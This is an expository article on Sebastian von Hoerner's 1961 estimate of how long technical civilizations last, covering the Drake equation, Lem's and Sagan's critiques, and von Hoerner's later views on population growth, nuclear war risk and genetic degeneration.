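# Von Hoerner's 1961 estimate of how long technical civilizations last

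## The search for signals and the Drake equation, 1959 to 1961

On 8 December 1961 *Science* published "The Search for Signals from Other Civilizations", an article by the German astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner (1919–2003). He defined a technical civilization as a society with the science and technology to send or receive signals between stars. The number of these civilizations and the distance to the nearest one depend on how long they last, and nobody had any data on that. Von Hoerner listed the ways a civilization could end, gave each a probability and a duration, and estimated an average lifetime of about 6,500 years. Astronomers have argued over the lifetime of civilizations ever since, and writers on human extinction now ask how long our own will last.

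In September 1959, a journal published a suggestion to search for other civilizations. By November 1961, shortly before von Hoerner's article appeared, one astronomer had carried out a search, and a small conference had met to discuss what its chances of success had been.

### Listening for a signal

In 1959, Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison, physicists at Cornell University, suggested searching for radio signals from other civilizations in a short article in *Nature*, which the magazine Cosmic Search (1979) reprinted for its twentieth anniversary. They did not try to count civilizations. They wrote that no theory could give a reliable probability for the formation of planets, the origin of life or the evolution of scientific societies. Instead, they assumed that a society near some Sun-like star had long ago opened a channel for newcomers to find, and considered which channel it would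 choose. Light and gamma rays would demand great power or complicated techniques, and a planet's atmosphere might absorb the lowest and highest radio frequencies. Within the wide radio band that remained, the obvious choice was 1,420 megacycles per second, a wavelength of 21 centimetres, because neutral hydrogen emits there and radio astronomers anywhere would know the line. Cocconi and Morrison picked out seven stars within 15 light years to search first. They expected the signal to be pulsed, perhaps counting out small prime numbers so that nobody could mistake it for a natural source.

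Cocconi and Morrison conceded in passing that "the lifetime of such societies is not known", but thought it unwarranted to deny that some might last for geological ages. Their proposal depends on that possibility, because if every such society lasted only a few centuries, hardly any would be around to keep a channel open.

Bracewell (1960), a radio scientist at Stanford University, doubted that anyone lives around the very nearest stars. In *Communications from Superior Galactic Communities*, he argued that unless advanced societies are extremely abundant, the nearest is probably at least ten times farther away, beyond 100 light years. From that distance, our Sun would be one of about a thousand likely stars, and he thought no society would run a thousand huge transmitters for years on the chance of an answer. He expected it to send out small automatic probes instead, and he advised astronomers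 to look for one inside the solar system.

This advice rested on a calculation linking the distance between civilizations to how long they last. Bracewell assumed that 10 billion stars in the Galaxy could support life and that each takes 5 billion years on average to produce an advanced society, which gives two new societies a year. If a thousand exist and the number is steady, two must also collapse each year, so the average society lasts 500 years. The nearest would be some 2,000 light years away. If ten million exist, the average lifetime is 5 million years and the nearest is 100 light years away. So if nobody had yet contacted us, the reason might be that advanced civilizations die too fast to become common. According to Papers Past's *Astronomer Thinks Message Waiting*, a newspaper report of June 1960, the *New York Times* asked more bluntly whether our civilization could last the few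 hundred years that contact would take or would blow itself up first.

By the time Bracewell's article appeared, Frank Drake, a young astronomer at the National Radio Astronomy Observatory in Green Bank, West Virginia, was already listening for signals. He had thought of the search independently of Cocconi and Morrison, and he chose the 21-centimetre line for a more practical reason than theirs. A colleague needed much the same receiver for conventional work, which made the project cheap and hard to criticize. Drake called it Project Ozma, after the princess in L. Frank Baum's Oz books. From April 1960 he pointed an 85-foot telescope at two Sun-like stars, Tau Ceti and Epsilon Eridani, both 11 or 12 light years away.

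On the first day, almost as soon as the telescope turned to Epsilon Eridani, the recorder went off the scale with eight pulses a second. The pulses stopped after a few minutes. When they came back about ten days later, a small horn antenna open to a wide stretch of sky picked them up as strongly as the telescope did, so they came from Earth, probably from an aircraft. Drake found nothing else in some 150 hours. His equipment could detect only transmitters about as strong as the most powerful on Earth, and he had searched only two stars. Given Bracewell's numbers, an empty result was to be expected.

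### The Drake equation

Drake (2010) recalled how the equation that carries his name began as the agenda for a meeting. In the summer of 1961 Peter Pearman, a staff officer of the Space Science Board of the National Academy of Sciences, telephoned to propose a conference at Green Bank on the prospects for further searches. The two of them could think of ten people, themselves included, who were giving the question any thought. Drake had to draw up the programme. He listed what one would need to know in order to judge the chances of a future Project Ozma, and then saw that the items, multiplied together, gave the number of civilizations there were to find. He wrote the result on the blackboard on 1 November 1961:

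N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

N is the number of detectable civilizations in our galaxy now, and L is the average number of years a civilization stays in the technical, detectable state. An early printed version of the equation appears in Sagan (1963), *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Spaceflight*. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who had attended the meeting, credited the method mainly to Drake and gave a value for every factor. Drake gave his own values half a century later in *The Drake Equation Turns 50*, an interview with his daughter, the science journalist Nadia Drake.

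| Factor | Meaning | Sagan | Drake |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | Stars formed per year, averaged over the Galaxy's history | 10 | 10 |
| fp | Fraction of stars with planets | 1 | 0.8 |
| ne | Planets per system that are suitable for life | 1 | 3 |
| fl | Fraction of those planets on which life begins | 1 | 1 |
| fi | Fraction of living planets on which intelligence evolves | 0.1 | 1 |
| fc | Fraction of those on which a technical civilization arises | 0.1 | 1 |
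| Product | New technical civilizations per year | 0.1 | 24 |

The participants in 1961 put the product of the equation's other factors at roughly 1, so N roughly equaled L. Otto Struve, the observatory's director, closed the meeting with a toast to the value of L. Drake kept using the shortcut "N equals L", although his later values for the other factors multiply to 24.

The product of the first six factors is the birth rate of technical civilizations. R is in stars per year and the other five are plain numbers, so the product is in civilizations per year. Multiplying this birth rate by a lifetime gives the number alive. Suppose one new civilization arises each year and each lasts exactly 6,500 years. Those alive today began within the last 6,500 years, one per year, so there are 6,500 of them. Next year another begins and the oldest ends, so the total stays the same.

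The lifetimes need not be equal. If half of the new civilizations last 1,000 years and the other half last 12,000, one of each kind starts every two years. At any time, there are then 500 short-lived civilizations and 6,000 long-lived ones. The total is again 6,500, because the mean lifetime is 6,500 years.

Since only the mean counts, a few very long lives can swamp everything else. In his interview Drake imagined that 99 per cent of civilizations are detectable for 70 years and that the remaining 1 per cent, out of altruism, transmit for a billion. L is then about 10 million years. He found it offensive to intuition that an invented 1 per cent should decide the answer, so he turned to the geometric mean, which damps extreme values, and quoted 10,000 years. His complaint is fair but the cure doesn't work. The number alive depends on the arithmetic mean, and with any other kind of average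 in its place the equation no longer yields N. (Nor does the geometric mean of his example come to 10,000 years. It is about 80.)

The birth rate and lifetimes of civilizations must also have held steady for at least as long as the longest-lived civilizations last. Bracewell assumed this condition, which he called "secular equilibrium". It is a mild assumption if lifetimes are a few thousand years, since the galaxy is about 10 billion years old. It fails if they are billions of years, because the number of civilizations would still be growing.

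### What L measures

Astronomers can estimate the early factors with telescopes. For R, Sagan divided the Galaxy's roughly 100 billion stars by its age of about 10 billion years and got ten stars a year. In 1961 the fraction of stars with planets still had to be inferred from how stars spin. Bracewell noted that the Sun spins slowly because its planets hold 98 per cent of the solar system's angular momentum, and similar stars also spin slowly, so they probably have planets too. Nobody could check this because, as von Hoerner (1973) pointed out in *Astronomical Aspects of Interstellar Communication*, from the nearest stars the Earth would appear 1,500 million times fainter than the Sun and only one second of arc away from it. NASA's Kepler telescope has since shown that most Sun-like stars do have planets, and has begun to show how many of those planets are small. Estimates of the three factors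 for life, intelligence and technology are still based only on the Earth.

Von Hoerner liked to say that one can do statistics with a sample of one if one knows the rules. The rules, as he explained them to Gearhart in *FORUM*, a 1979 interview, are that the one case is the best available guess at the average and that it gives no idea of how wrong the guess may be. For L there isn't even one case, because our own technical civilization hasn't ended. Its history gives only a minimum, which Drake put at about 70 years of easy detectability. Further astronomy of the ordinary kind won't help unless it finds other civilizations. Until then, anyone who wants a figure for L has to reason about what might end the technical state.

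The technical state can end while the species survives. Sagan defined L as the lifetime of a civilization with "both the interest and the capability" for interstellar communication, and a society can lose only the interest. Von Hoerner, in his 1973 article, attached L to a "technical state of mind", in which science and technology dominate for a time and attract genius and public money. People then turn to something else, and technology merely keeps things going. Drake gave the example of cable and direct satellite television, which leak far less into space than the old broadcasting masts did, so the Earth may soon become harder to detect without anything having gone wrong on it. Total war could end both the technical state and the species at once. Because an estimate of L covers both extinction and changes of habit, it cannot be read directly as a forecast of how long humanity will survive.

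A planet that loses one technical civilization may later produce another, which this account calls recurrence. Drake's equation has no obvious place for recurrence. The factor fc is a fraction of planets, so each planet counts at most once, however many civilizations arise there in succession.

### Von Hoerner in 1961

Von Hoerner came to the subject from theoretical physics. He took his doctorate at Göttingen in 1951 under Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, with whom he worked on turbulence and shock fronts in cosmic gas. He then moved to Heidelberg, where he studied the motions of stars in groups, using a machine so slow that the calculations took up his weekends for several months. Struve knew his papers and invited him to Green Bank for a year. Von Hoerner wrote back that he knew nothing about radio astronomy, which Struve said he already knew.

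The visit coincided with Project Ozma. Von Hoerner had no part in the project, but in *Interview with Sebastian Von Hoerner on 20 August 1979* (Sullivan 1979), he recalled watching Drake work every day and discussing it with him over coffee. He had wondered about life around other stars since boyhood. After the visit, he returned to Heidelberg to decide whether to move permanently, and he joined the Green Bank staff in 1962.

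Von Hoerner was in Germany when Drake wrote the equation on the blackboard, and Sagan's list of the eleven people present does not include him. His article came out a little over five weeks later, which left little time to hear of a new method, write a paper based on it and publish it. But Drake said that he had been thinking about the factors for months before the meeting, and the two men had talked daily the year before. Von Hoerner's memories of those coffee breaks do not establish how much of the later equation he and Drake had already discussed.

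His 1973 calculation offers a further clue. He multiplied the number of habitable planets by L/T, where T is the time since intelligence first appeared on the oldest of them. If each planet passes through one technical phase of length L during T, a share L/T of the planets is in that phase at any given moment. For illustration he took 2,000 million habitable planets, a T of 5,000 million years and an L of 100,000 years, and got 40,000 civilizations. Dividing the planets by T first gives 0.4 new civilizations a year, which over 100,000 years again makes 40,000. This is the same as Drake's multiplication of birth rate by lifetime, except that it starts from the total number of planets instead of the number of stars formed each year.

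Von Hoerner's calculation also matches the one Bracewell published in May 1960, including the figure of 5 billion years. A published model therefore existed well over a year before the Green Bank meeting, and von Hoerner did not need Drake's equation to make his calculation. The dates and the form of the calculation both suggest that he reached an equivalent formula independently of Drake, though they do not prove it.

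Von Hoerner could also accept a very rough value of L because the distance to the nearest technical civilization varies only with the cube root of T/L. If L were wrong by a factor of a thousand, the distance would be wrong by a factor of ten. With his 1973 figures, the nearest habitable planet is 15 light years away and the nearest technical civilization about 500.

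## The 1961 estimate: four fates and an average of 6,500 years

Taking the cube root reduces the effect of large errors in L, but von Hoerner still needed a value for it. He based his estimate on what drives science and technology on Earth and where those drives are likely to lead. The astronomer A. G. W. Cameron reprinted the paper in the 1963 collection *Interstellar Communication*. The Polish writer Stanisław Lem criticized the paper at length in *Summa Technologiae* (1964). Lem drew on a 1962 book by the Soviet astrophysicist Iosif Shklovskii, and his chapter sets out most of von Hoerner's results.

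### The premises

Von Hoerner's basic assumption, usually called the principle of mediocrity, was that whatever seems peculiar to us is one case among many, and probably an average one. In 1973 he called the opposite view megalomania, but he also saw a bias in his own. The question of whether most stars have planets can only come up on a planet, so the one case we know is not a random draw. The same problem affects estimates of how long technical civilizations last, because only a technical civilization can ask the question, and it must ask before it ends.

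Mediocrity therefore cannot supply a value for L, but it does allow one to treat the Earth's troubles as typical. Von Hoerner's other two premises describe those troubles. One is that the technical state of mind will pass. The other is that the motives that build a technical civilization also threaten it. Universe Today's *Beyond "Fermi's Paradox" IX* quotes the 1961 paper, in which he traced technology largely to "the fight for supremacy and the desire for an easy life". In his view, the first leads to total destruction and the second to biological or mental degeneration.

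Von Hoerner wrote that the two drives tend to destroy "if they are not controlled in time". *A Statistical Estimation of the Occurrence of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2020), a simulation of where intelligent life might arise in the Galaxy, omits this condition and says he suggested that progress will "inevitably" end in destruction and degeneration. He assumed that every technical state ends somehow, but he didn't think every civilization destroys itself.

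### The sum

The premises lead to four fates. The struggle for supremacy can kill everything on a planet, or only its higher forms of life. The wish for an easy life can produce physical or mental degeneration. A healthy society may also lose interest in science, since the technical state of mind is temporary. Von Hoerner gave each fate a probability and a typical duration, multiplied the two, and added up the results. Lem reports a total of 65 per cent for self-destruction and 35 per cent for the other causes, with an average of 6,500 years. The table breaks these figures down, using the values commonly attributed to von Hoerner's paper.

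| Fate | Probability | Duration (years) | Probability × duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction of all life | 0.05 | 100 | 5 |
| Destruction of higher life only | 0.60 | 30 | 18 |
| Physical or mental degeneration | 0.15 | 30,000 | 4,500 |
| Loss of interest in science and technology | 0.20 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| No limit | 0 | – | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 6,523 |

These entries reproduce Lem's totals and also von Hoerner's figure for the age of a contacted civilization, which is worked out below. The agreement is good evidence for the two long durations, since both results depend heavily on them, but weak evidence for the two short ones. If the 30 years were really 50, the average would be only 12 years higher, too small a change to notice in an average of 6,500.

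### Which entries matter

Self-destruction has a 65 per cent probability but adds only 23 years to the 6,523-year average. If von Hoerner had allowed ten times as long before each kind of destruction, the average would have risen by about 200 years. The average is also a poor guide to any particular civilization. Sixty per cent of civilizations last 30 years, so the median is also 30 years, and no fate in the table takes close to 6,500 years.

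If no civilization destroyed itself, and the 65 per cent assigned to self-destruction were divided between degeneration and loss of interest in their existing proportions, L would rise to about 18,600 years, nearly three times the original figure. By the cube-root rule, the distance between neighbours would fall by only about 30 per cent. So someone who thinks von Hoerner was far too pessimistic about war has little reason to dispute his average.

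A more pessimistic assumption changes L much more. Gertz (2021), in *The Drake Equation at 60*, includes von Hoerner among early supporters of the search who felt that "as many as 99%" of civilizations would destroy themselves long before making contact. The 1961 paper puts the share at 65 per cent. Changing only that figure to 99 per cent would reduce L to about 220 years, a thirtieth of the published estimate. Nearly all of the average comes from civilizations that escape destruction, and their share rises from 35 per cent to 100 if destruction is abolished but falls to 1 per cent with Gertz's figure.

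Lem's main objection was to the 65 per cent probability of self-destruction. He thought von Hoerner had mistaken an accident of the Earth's history for a law of the universe. In Lem's view, two hostile powers faced each other with nuclear weapons only because the Second World War had gone a certain way. Had Hitler valued physics, or kept the scientists who fled, one power might have got the bomb first and, perhaps after a number of wars, left humanity "decimated but united". Lem argued that on many planets no pair of equal rivals would ever form, so mutual destruction could not happen. This is a reasonable objection to the 65 per cent, but it affects the 6,500-year average much less, because the probability taken from war has to go to one of the slow fates, and even moving all of it only triples the average.

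The degeneration entry is more likely to be the weak point. It supplies 4,500 years, more than two thirds of the total, and it depends on two guesses, that 15 per cent of civilizations degenerate and that they take 30,000 years to do so. That is several times longer than recorded history, and nobody has watched a society degenerate from comfort over anything close to that time. L would be about 2,500 years if the process took 3,000 years, and about 47,000 if it took 300,000. The next largest entry, loss of interest, has no better support.

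Von Hoerner assigned zero probability to a civilization without a time limit, and Lem objected that this turns a statistical rule into fatalism. If 1 per cent of civilizations lasted a million years each, with the probability taken evenly from the other fates, L would be about 16,500 years. If one in a thousand lasted a billion years, L would exceed a million. No other entry in the table can change the result so much, and it is very hard to see how anyone in 1961 could have distinguished a probability of zero from one in a thousand.

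Lem called the probabilities arbitrarily chosen, and no data existed to base them on. A chapter in a Soviet collection edited by Kaplan (1971), *Extraterrestrial Civilizations*, went further and denied that modern science could give "even a rough estimate" of how long an era of intelligent life typically lasts. That criticism is fair if the 6,500 years is treated as a measurement. But von Hoerner's table makes his opinions explicit, so a reader who disagrees with one can change it and see how the average changes, which isn't possible with a bare guess at L.

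### Neighbours and predecessors

According to Lem, von Hoerner put the distance between civilizations at 1,000 light years. That distance corresponds to about one star in 3 million having a technical civilization now. Calculating this fraction from a civilization's lifetime also requires the share of stars with a habitable planet, the number of civilizations each such planet produces, and the time over which they are spread.

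Von Hoerner allowed for technical civilizations to recur on the same planet at intervals of some hundreds of millions of years, and he put the average at four per habitable planet. The two kinds of destruction barely affect the average lifetime, but they have quite different effects on recurrence. If only the higher animals die, evolution can resume from the surviving life, but if all life dies, it has to begin again from chemistry, and the star may not last long enough.

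The published fraction can be roughly reconstructed. In his 1973 article von Hoerner cited a 1959 estimate by the astronomer Su-Shu Huang that 5 per cent of stars may have habitable planets. If each of these planets has four civilizations of 6,500 years at random moments within 5 billion years, then the share of stars with a living civilization is

0.05 × 4 × 6,500 / 5,000,000,000

or one in 3.8 million, which is close to his figure. Lem has von Hoerner starting from a smaller share, one star in 150 with planets. That would give one in 29 million, so it cannot belong to the same calculation unless some other number was very different. The "one in 3 million" also can't be the share of stars with *habitable planets*. If it were, the Galaxy would have room for less than one technical civilization at a time.

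The cube root of 3 million is about 144, so civilizations 1,000 light years apart imply stars about 7 light years apart. In 1973 von Hoerner used 3 light years, which would have put the civilizations a little over 400 light years apart. Much of this difference could come from how spacing is defined. Near the Sun, a cube that holds one star on average has sides of six or seven light years, but when stars are scattered at random, the nearest one is typically only a little more than half that distance away. Likewise, civilizations with a spacing of 1,000 light years would typically have their nearest neighbours about 550 light years away.

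An average of four civilizations per planet also means that a contacted civilization has a 75 per cent chance of not being the first on its planet, since only one in four is. This holds even if the number varies between planets, provided that each produces at least one. Our own civilization shows no sign of having had a predecessor on Earth, so by von Hoerner's figures we are among the one in four that came first, which is not unlikely enough to count against his estimate.

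This calculation treats the probabilities as frequencies, so 65 of every hundred civilizations destroy themselves. But under the principle of mediocrity, other civilizations may resemble ours so closely that they all tend to end in the same way. The 65 per cent is then how likely we think it is that this shared fate is self-destruction. The average stays at 6,500 years, but the likely number of civilizations changes. On the first reading, one in 3 million of the Galaxy's 150 billion stars has a living civilization, which makes 50,000. If all civilizations share one fate, there is a 60 per cent chance of about 230 and a 15 per cent chance of about 230,000. Only loss of interest gives a number near 50,000, at about 77,000. Lem objected that von Hoerner assumed too much similarity between planets. If that similarity is taken to its limit, his average becomes a poor guide to how many civilizations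 exist.

Von Hoerner's calculation used no observations, though Lem also wrote that he, Bracewell and Shklovskii had to accept a short lifetime because no signals had been heard. Drake's short search was in any case too small to support a firm conclusion. Lem argued that if civilizations lasted as long as their stars, they would be less than ten light years apart and we should have heard from them. If they lasted 100 million years each, they would be about 50 light years apart, which he still found doubtful. The distance reaches 1,000 light years, and the silence becomes easy to understand, only if they last less than 20,000 years.

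### The age of a contacted civilization

Long-lived civilizations are over-represented among those alive at any moment, just as long-stay patients are over-represented in a hospital on a random day. A patient who stays for a year is there on far more days than one who stays overnight. Statisticians call this length-biased sampling. In von Hoerner's table, civilizations that end through degeneration or loss of interest make up 35 per cent of those that arise but 99.6 per cent of those alive at any moment, because they contribute 6,500 of the 6,523 years in the average lifetime.

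The expected age of a living civilization follows in two steps. First, the chance that it belongs to a class with lifetime L is proportional to the class's probability times L. Second, we are equally likely to catch it at any point in its life, so its age is on average L/2. Putting these together gives

expected age = mean(L²) / (2 × mean(L))

The mean of L² is about 155 million, nearly all of it from degeneration. Dividing that by twice the mean lifetime of 6,523 years gives an average age of 11,900 years. Lem reports 12,000 years as von Hoerner's "most probable age" for the first civilization we contact, which is close enough to suggest that von Hoerner used this formula or an equivalent. "Most probable" is imprecise, because the figure is an average. The youngest ages are the most common, since every civilization is young once and only some grow old. Half of the living civilizations would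 be younger than about 9,300 years.

The result depends on how unequal the lifetimes are. If every civilization lasted exactly 6,500 years, the average age would be half that. *Contact Inequality* (2020) studies the same effect with an exponential distribution, in which short lives are common and long ones increasingly rare. There the average age of a living civilization equals the mean lifetime, so von Hoerner's 6,500 years would give 6,500. His own mixture of very short and very long lives is more unequal still, and it nearly doubles that figure. The paper notes that an exponential curve with a mean of 336 years also fits the lifetimes of past human civilizations, though it warns that this sample is neither representative nor unbiased. (None of them had radio, either.)

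Von Hoerner put the chance that our first contact would be with a civilization in our own phase at 0.5 per cent, so almost any civilization we might hear from would be past that phase. The most common kind of civilization in his estimate survives for 30 years, which is 0.46 per cent of the average lifetime of 6,523 years. His figure therefore fits a phase of about 30 years.

Von Hoerner's 1961 estimate is hard to reconcile with the principle of mediocrity. In 1973 he wrote that probably half of all civilizations are more advanced than we are, as one would expect if we are average. But by his 1961 figures, more than 99 per cent of existing technical civilizations are older than ours was then. Both statements can be true only if the less advanced half consists of societies without the technology to send a signal.

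### Contact and survival

If the nearest civilizations are 1,000 light years away, an answer takes 2,000 years. Mind Matters (2020), an opinion and news site, quotes von Hoerner's warning that the wait may exceed the "longevity of the technical state of mind". In his table, it does for the 65 per cent of civilizations that destroy themselves within a century. The others last at least 10,000 years, long enough for five questions and answers, and they make up almost all the civilizations that exist at any given time.

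Von Hoerner thought that contact might itself lengthen a civilization's life. As Lem describes the argument, chance will scatter civilizations unevenly, so in some places several will arise close together. These neighbours wait only a small part of their lifetimes for an answer, so they can exchange experience, and what they learn helps them survive. When civilizations live longer, more of them exist at once, the distances between them shrink and exchanges become quicker. If L grows tenfold, the distance to a neighbour roughly halves, and about twenty times as many exchanges fit into one lifetime. Shklovskii compared the process to organisms multiplying in favourable surroundings.

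First contact would be difficult. In 1973 von Hoerner worked out how long a society would have to transmit and listen to achieve it, assuming that a civilization on one habitable planet in ten made such an attempt at some time. The longer each attempt lasts, the more of them overlap and the closer the nearest partner is, but each must last long enough for a reply to arrive. Both conditions are met when the nearest partner is 3,000 light years away and each attempt lasts 6,000 years. That is nearly all of the 6,500-year average lifetime he estimated in 1961.

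Listening alone requires less patience than a two-way exchange. Von Hoerner told Gearhart in 1979 that one-way communication should never be underestimated, since the ancient Greeks had shaped Western culture without answering any questions. He said that whoever is still transmitting has survived the dangers we face and might have good advice, and that joining a galactic culture would "probably" assure our continued existence. A message already on its way could reach a young civilization within its dangerous first decades, while a reply to a question would arrive too late. For the advice to help, the civilization would have to understand it, and the people who control the weapons would have to follow it.

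Lem accepted the mechanism and asked why it hadn't worked already. He reasoned that among so many civilizations a few should have lasted a million years, and even those few could have started the process and drawn in much of the Galaxy. He found the absence of any trace of them inexplicable. There is an answer in von Hoerner's table. Its longest entry is 30,000 years, but a signal needs about 100,000 years to cross the Galaxy, so a network spanning the Galaxy would have to outlast all the civilizations that founded it.

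## Replies and von Hoerner's own revisions, 1962 to 1979

Carl Sagan was among the first to answer the 1961 estimate. In November 1962 he told a meeting of the American Rocket Society that the Galaxy probably holds about a million advanced civilizations. When he published the talk as *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Spaceflight*, he cited von Hoerner's "very pessimistic estimates" as part of his reason for publishing it. Over the next seventeen years von Hoerner changed his mind about the value of L, travel between stars, and whether civilizations have to end at all.

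### A million civilizations

Sagan thought a technical civilization would probably either destroy itself within a century of becoming able to communicate or learn to live with itself. In the second case, he thought it was unlikely to destroy itself later and could last more than 100 million years. The Galaxy would hold fewer than ten civilizations if all of them followed the first course, and more than ten million if all followed the second. Sagan guessed that "at least a few per cent" last that long, and he set L at about 10 million years. If one new civilization appears every ten years, the Galaxy would then hold about a million, with the nearest several hundred light years away.

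A few long-lived civilizations are enough to raise the average lifetime, L, greatly. In Drake's example, an altruistic 1 per cent transmit for a billion years, which brings L to 10 million years. The other 99 per cent add only about 6,500 years if they last as long as von Hoerner's civilizations did. Sagan could therefore leave von Hoerner's views on war, degeneration and boredom almost unchanged. He only had to replace von Hoerner's zero probability for civilizations without a time limit with a small one.

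Sagan did give reasons for that small number. He thought a society that had survived its first century would control its own heredity, so genetic change could not undo it. He also thought it would not lose interest in communication while it had so many flourishing neighbours. This second reason is circular, since the neighbours are there only if civilizations last. Sagan saw that L depends on N as well as N on L, but this allows two consistent outcomes, and his argument gives no way to choose between them. In a crowded galaxy civilizations keep one another interested, while in a nearly empty one each listens for a while, hears nothing and gives up.

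In 1966 Sagan and Iosif Shklovskii published *Intelligent Life in the Universe*. A passage on Babelio, a site that collects quotations, gives their estimate as between 50,000 and a million civilizations substantially more advanced than ours, with a few hundred to 1,000 light years between neighbours. The pessimistic end of that range almost exactly matches von Hoerner's 1961 estimate of about 50,000 civilizations 1,000 light years apart. Sagan's L was about 1,500 times von Hoerner's, but their values of N were much closer because von Hoerner's figures imply six to eight new civilizations a year against Sagan's one in ten years, which largely offsets the difference in L. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) notes that all three men concluded that the precision of the Drake equation depends mainly on L.

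Sagan's best guess remained a million civilizations. He and Drake repeated it in "The Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence" (*Scientific American*, 1975) and put the nearest one about 300 light years away. They allowed that civilizations might tend to destroy themselves at about our level, but argued that the number would still be large if a small fraction survived. On their figures, astronomers would have to listen to 200,000 stars for a fair chance of one success, and had so far tried a little over 200. In *Xenology*, Freitas (1979) described a debate between optimists, who put L at 100 million years because dinosaurs and ants had lasted that long, and pessimists, who cited nuclear arsenals and put it at decades. A lifetime of several thousand years falls between these estimates. With the birth rate Freitas used, the number of civilizations ranged from one for the pessimists to a million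 for the optimists.

Lem also doubted that we would recognize other civilizations if they existed. In *Votum separatum*, part of his book (English translation, Lem 2013), he imagines creatures on a violently changeable planet who learn to alter their own bodies instead of their surroundings. If intelligence takes many such forms, each busy with its "own planetary matters", the Galaxy could be full of civilizations and we would still receive no signals. Elsewhere in the book he asked whether an advanced civilization needs ever more energy or just better regulation. In the 1970s von Hoerner arrived at a rather similar picture of societies that survive by regulating themselves and do nothing we could see, and he considered this outcome a disaster.

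### A new value for L

In his 1973 article von Hoerner set L at 100,000 years, fifteen times his earlier average. He called the number "just a free guess" and did not include a table of possible fates, as he had in 1961. The guess gives 40,000 civilizations and a distance of 500 light years, surprisingly close to the 1961 results, because he had lowered other inputs. He now assumed that 1 per cent of stars have habitable planets, whereas the 1961 figures seem to imply about 5 per cent, and that each planet produces one technical civilization instead of four.

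Von Hoerner's attention had shifted from the average lifetime of civilizations to the dangers that limit it. *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion* (von Hoerner 1975), which began as a contribution to a volume for Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker's sixtieth birthday, gives the fullest account. It describes three crises that he expected every emerging civilization to meet: overpopulation, self-destruction and genetic degeneration. He expected a fourth, stagnation, to result from surviving the other three.

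Von Hoerner thought the three problems were so hard because people had always relied on something outside their own society to solve them. When Europe was crowded, Europeans emigrated. Tribes and kingdoms united by finding a common enemy, and when an empire decayed, "healthy young barbarians" took over. A civilization that fills its whole planet has no empty continent, foreign enemy or barbarians left.

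### The population forecast for 2026

A population that grows by a constant percentage doubles at regular intervals. Von Hoerner pointed out that human numbers had grown faster than this, because over 2,000 years the growth rate had itself risen about fortyfold, in step with the population. If the rate is proportional to the population N, then

dN/dt = aN², and so N = 1 / (a × (T − t))

and N becomes infinite at a definite date T. The time left is 1/(aN). With a = 5 × 10⁻¹² per year and 3.73 billion people in 1972, it came to 54 years, which put T in 2026.

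Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, had already fitted this kind of curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They reasoned that crowded fruit flies in a milk bottle only compete, but humans communicate and can form coalitions against nature, so a larger population may live better and grow faster. In their best fit, population became infinite late in 2026, with an error of five and a half years, and the paper's full title gave the day as Friday, 13 November. They thought technology would keep up with the demand for food, so our descendants would not starve but would "be squeezed to death".

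The world's population has not followed that curve. The formula of von Foerster and colleagues gives nearly 27 billion people for 2020, when the actual population was about 7.9 billion. In its 2024 projections, the United Nations put the population at 8.2 billion, growing by a little under 0.9 per cent a year, and expected a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Growth peaked at just over 2 per cent a year in the 1960s, so the curve was already starting to bend when von Hoerner wrote that he could see no sign of it.

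Von Hoerner forecast that something drastic would happen within a few decades, through either great effort or great suffering, before the population could become infinite. Fertility did fall drastically, from nearly five children per woman around 1970 to a little over two now. But he had also argued in 1973, citing the ecologist Garrett Hardin, that voluntary birth control must fail because the people reasonable enough to practise it would leave fewer descendants. Governments would therefore have to impose it. Some governments did use compulsion, China's above all, yet birth rates fell about as far in many countries that did not. So the only civilization we can observe is getting through its population crisis without the worldwide regimentation that von Hoerner thought survival would require.

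His argument that emigration could not help was stronger. If a civilization's numbers grow by 2 per cent a year, the volume of space it occupies must grow at the same rate. Even if it can travel at nearly the speed of light, its growth must slow once the radius reaches 150 light years, because the edge would then have to move outward at the speed of light. Von Hoerner counted 30,000 habitable planets inside that sphere, enough for 500 years. (This seems to be a mistake. At the density of stars he stated, the sphere holds about 30,000 stars, not 500,000, and fewer than 2,000 habitable planets. They would fill up in under 400 years, which strengthens his argument.) A shell built around the Sun from the material of Jupiter would gain about 1,000 years.

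### The risk of war

By von Hoerner's estimate, the world in 1972 had nuclear weapons equivalent to 40,000 megatons of TNT, about ten tons for each living person. But the size of the stockpile was not what worried him most. Following an argument of von Weizsäcker's, he held that mutual deterrence is stable only with certain kinds and numbers of weapons, and that weapons go out of date about every seven years. During each change there may be a time when striking first looks safer than waiting. Let q be the chance of nuclear war at each change. Peace then lasts for t years with probability (1 − q)^(t/7), and the chance of war within that time is

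Q = 1 − (1 − q)^(t/7)

If q is 10 per cent, peace has a 90 per cent chance of lasting seven years, an 81 per cent chance of lasting fourteen, and a 50 per cent chance of lasting 46.

The years since 1972 are a rough test. By 2026, 54 years had passed without a nuclear war, nearly eight of von Hoerner's seven-year periods.

| Chance of war every seven years (q) | Years until war is likelier than not | Chance of peace for 54 years |
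|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95 | 67% |
| 0.10 | 46 | 44% |
| 0.20 | 22 | 18% |
| 0.30 | 14 | 6% |

The record is evidence against the highest values of q but barely helps to choose among the lower ones. It favours a q of 5 per cent over one of 30 per cent by about ten to one, but over one of 10 per cent by only three to two. Even these odds somewhat overstate the strength of the evidence, because a war that killed everyone would have left nobody to look at the record. Von Hoerner's view that we "probably" had much less time than the 46 years now looks too gloomy, but his illustrative 10 per cent does not.

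The formula gives the chance of a nuclear war, not the chance that a technical civilization ends. It also treats q as constant, which makes war certain in the long run. For an even chance of lasting 100,000 years, von Hoerner's new value of L, a civilization would need a q of about one in 20,000. No society could last that long with a risk anywhere near 10 per cent. The arms race can therefore only be a temporary phase that a civilization either gets through or doesn't, and von Hoerner came to see all of his crises this way.

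### Genetic degeneration

In the 1961 estimate, degeneration had a duration of 30,000 years and contributed more than two thirds of the average. Von Hoerner now expected genetic degeneration to become serious after "some thousand years or so". By his account, medicine keeps people alive who would once have died young, and they pass on the genes that made them ill. Mutations, nearly all of them harmful, continue as before, but natural selection no longer removes them. The only solution he saw was "artificial or at least selective breeding".

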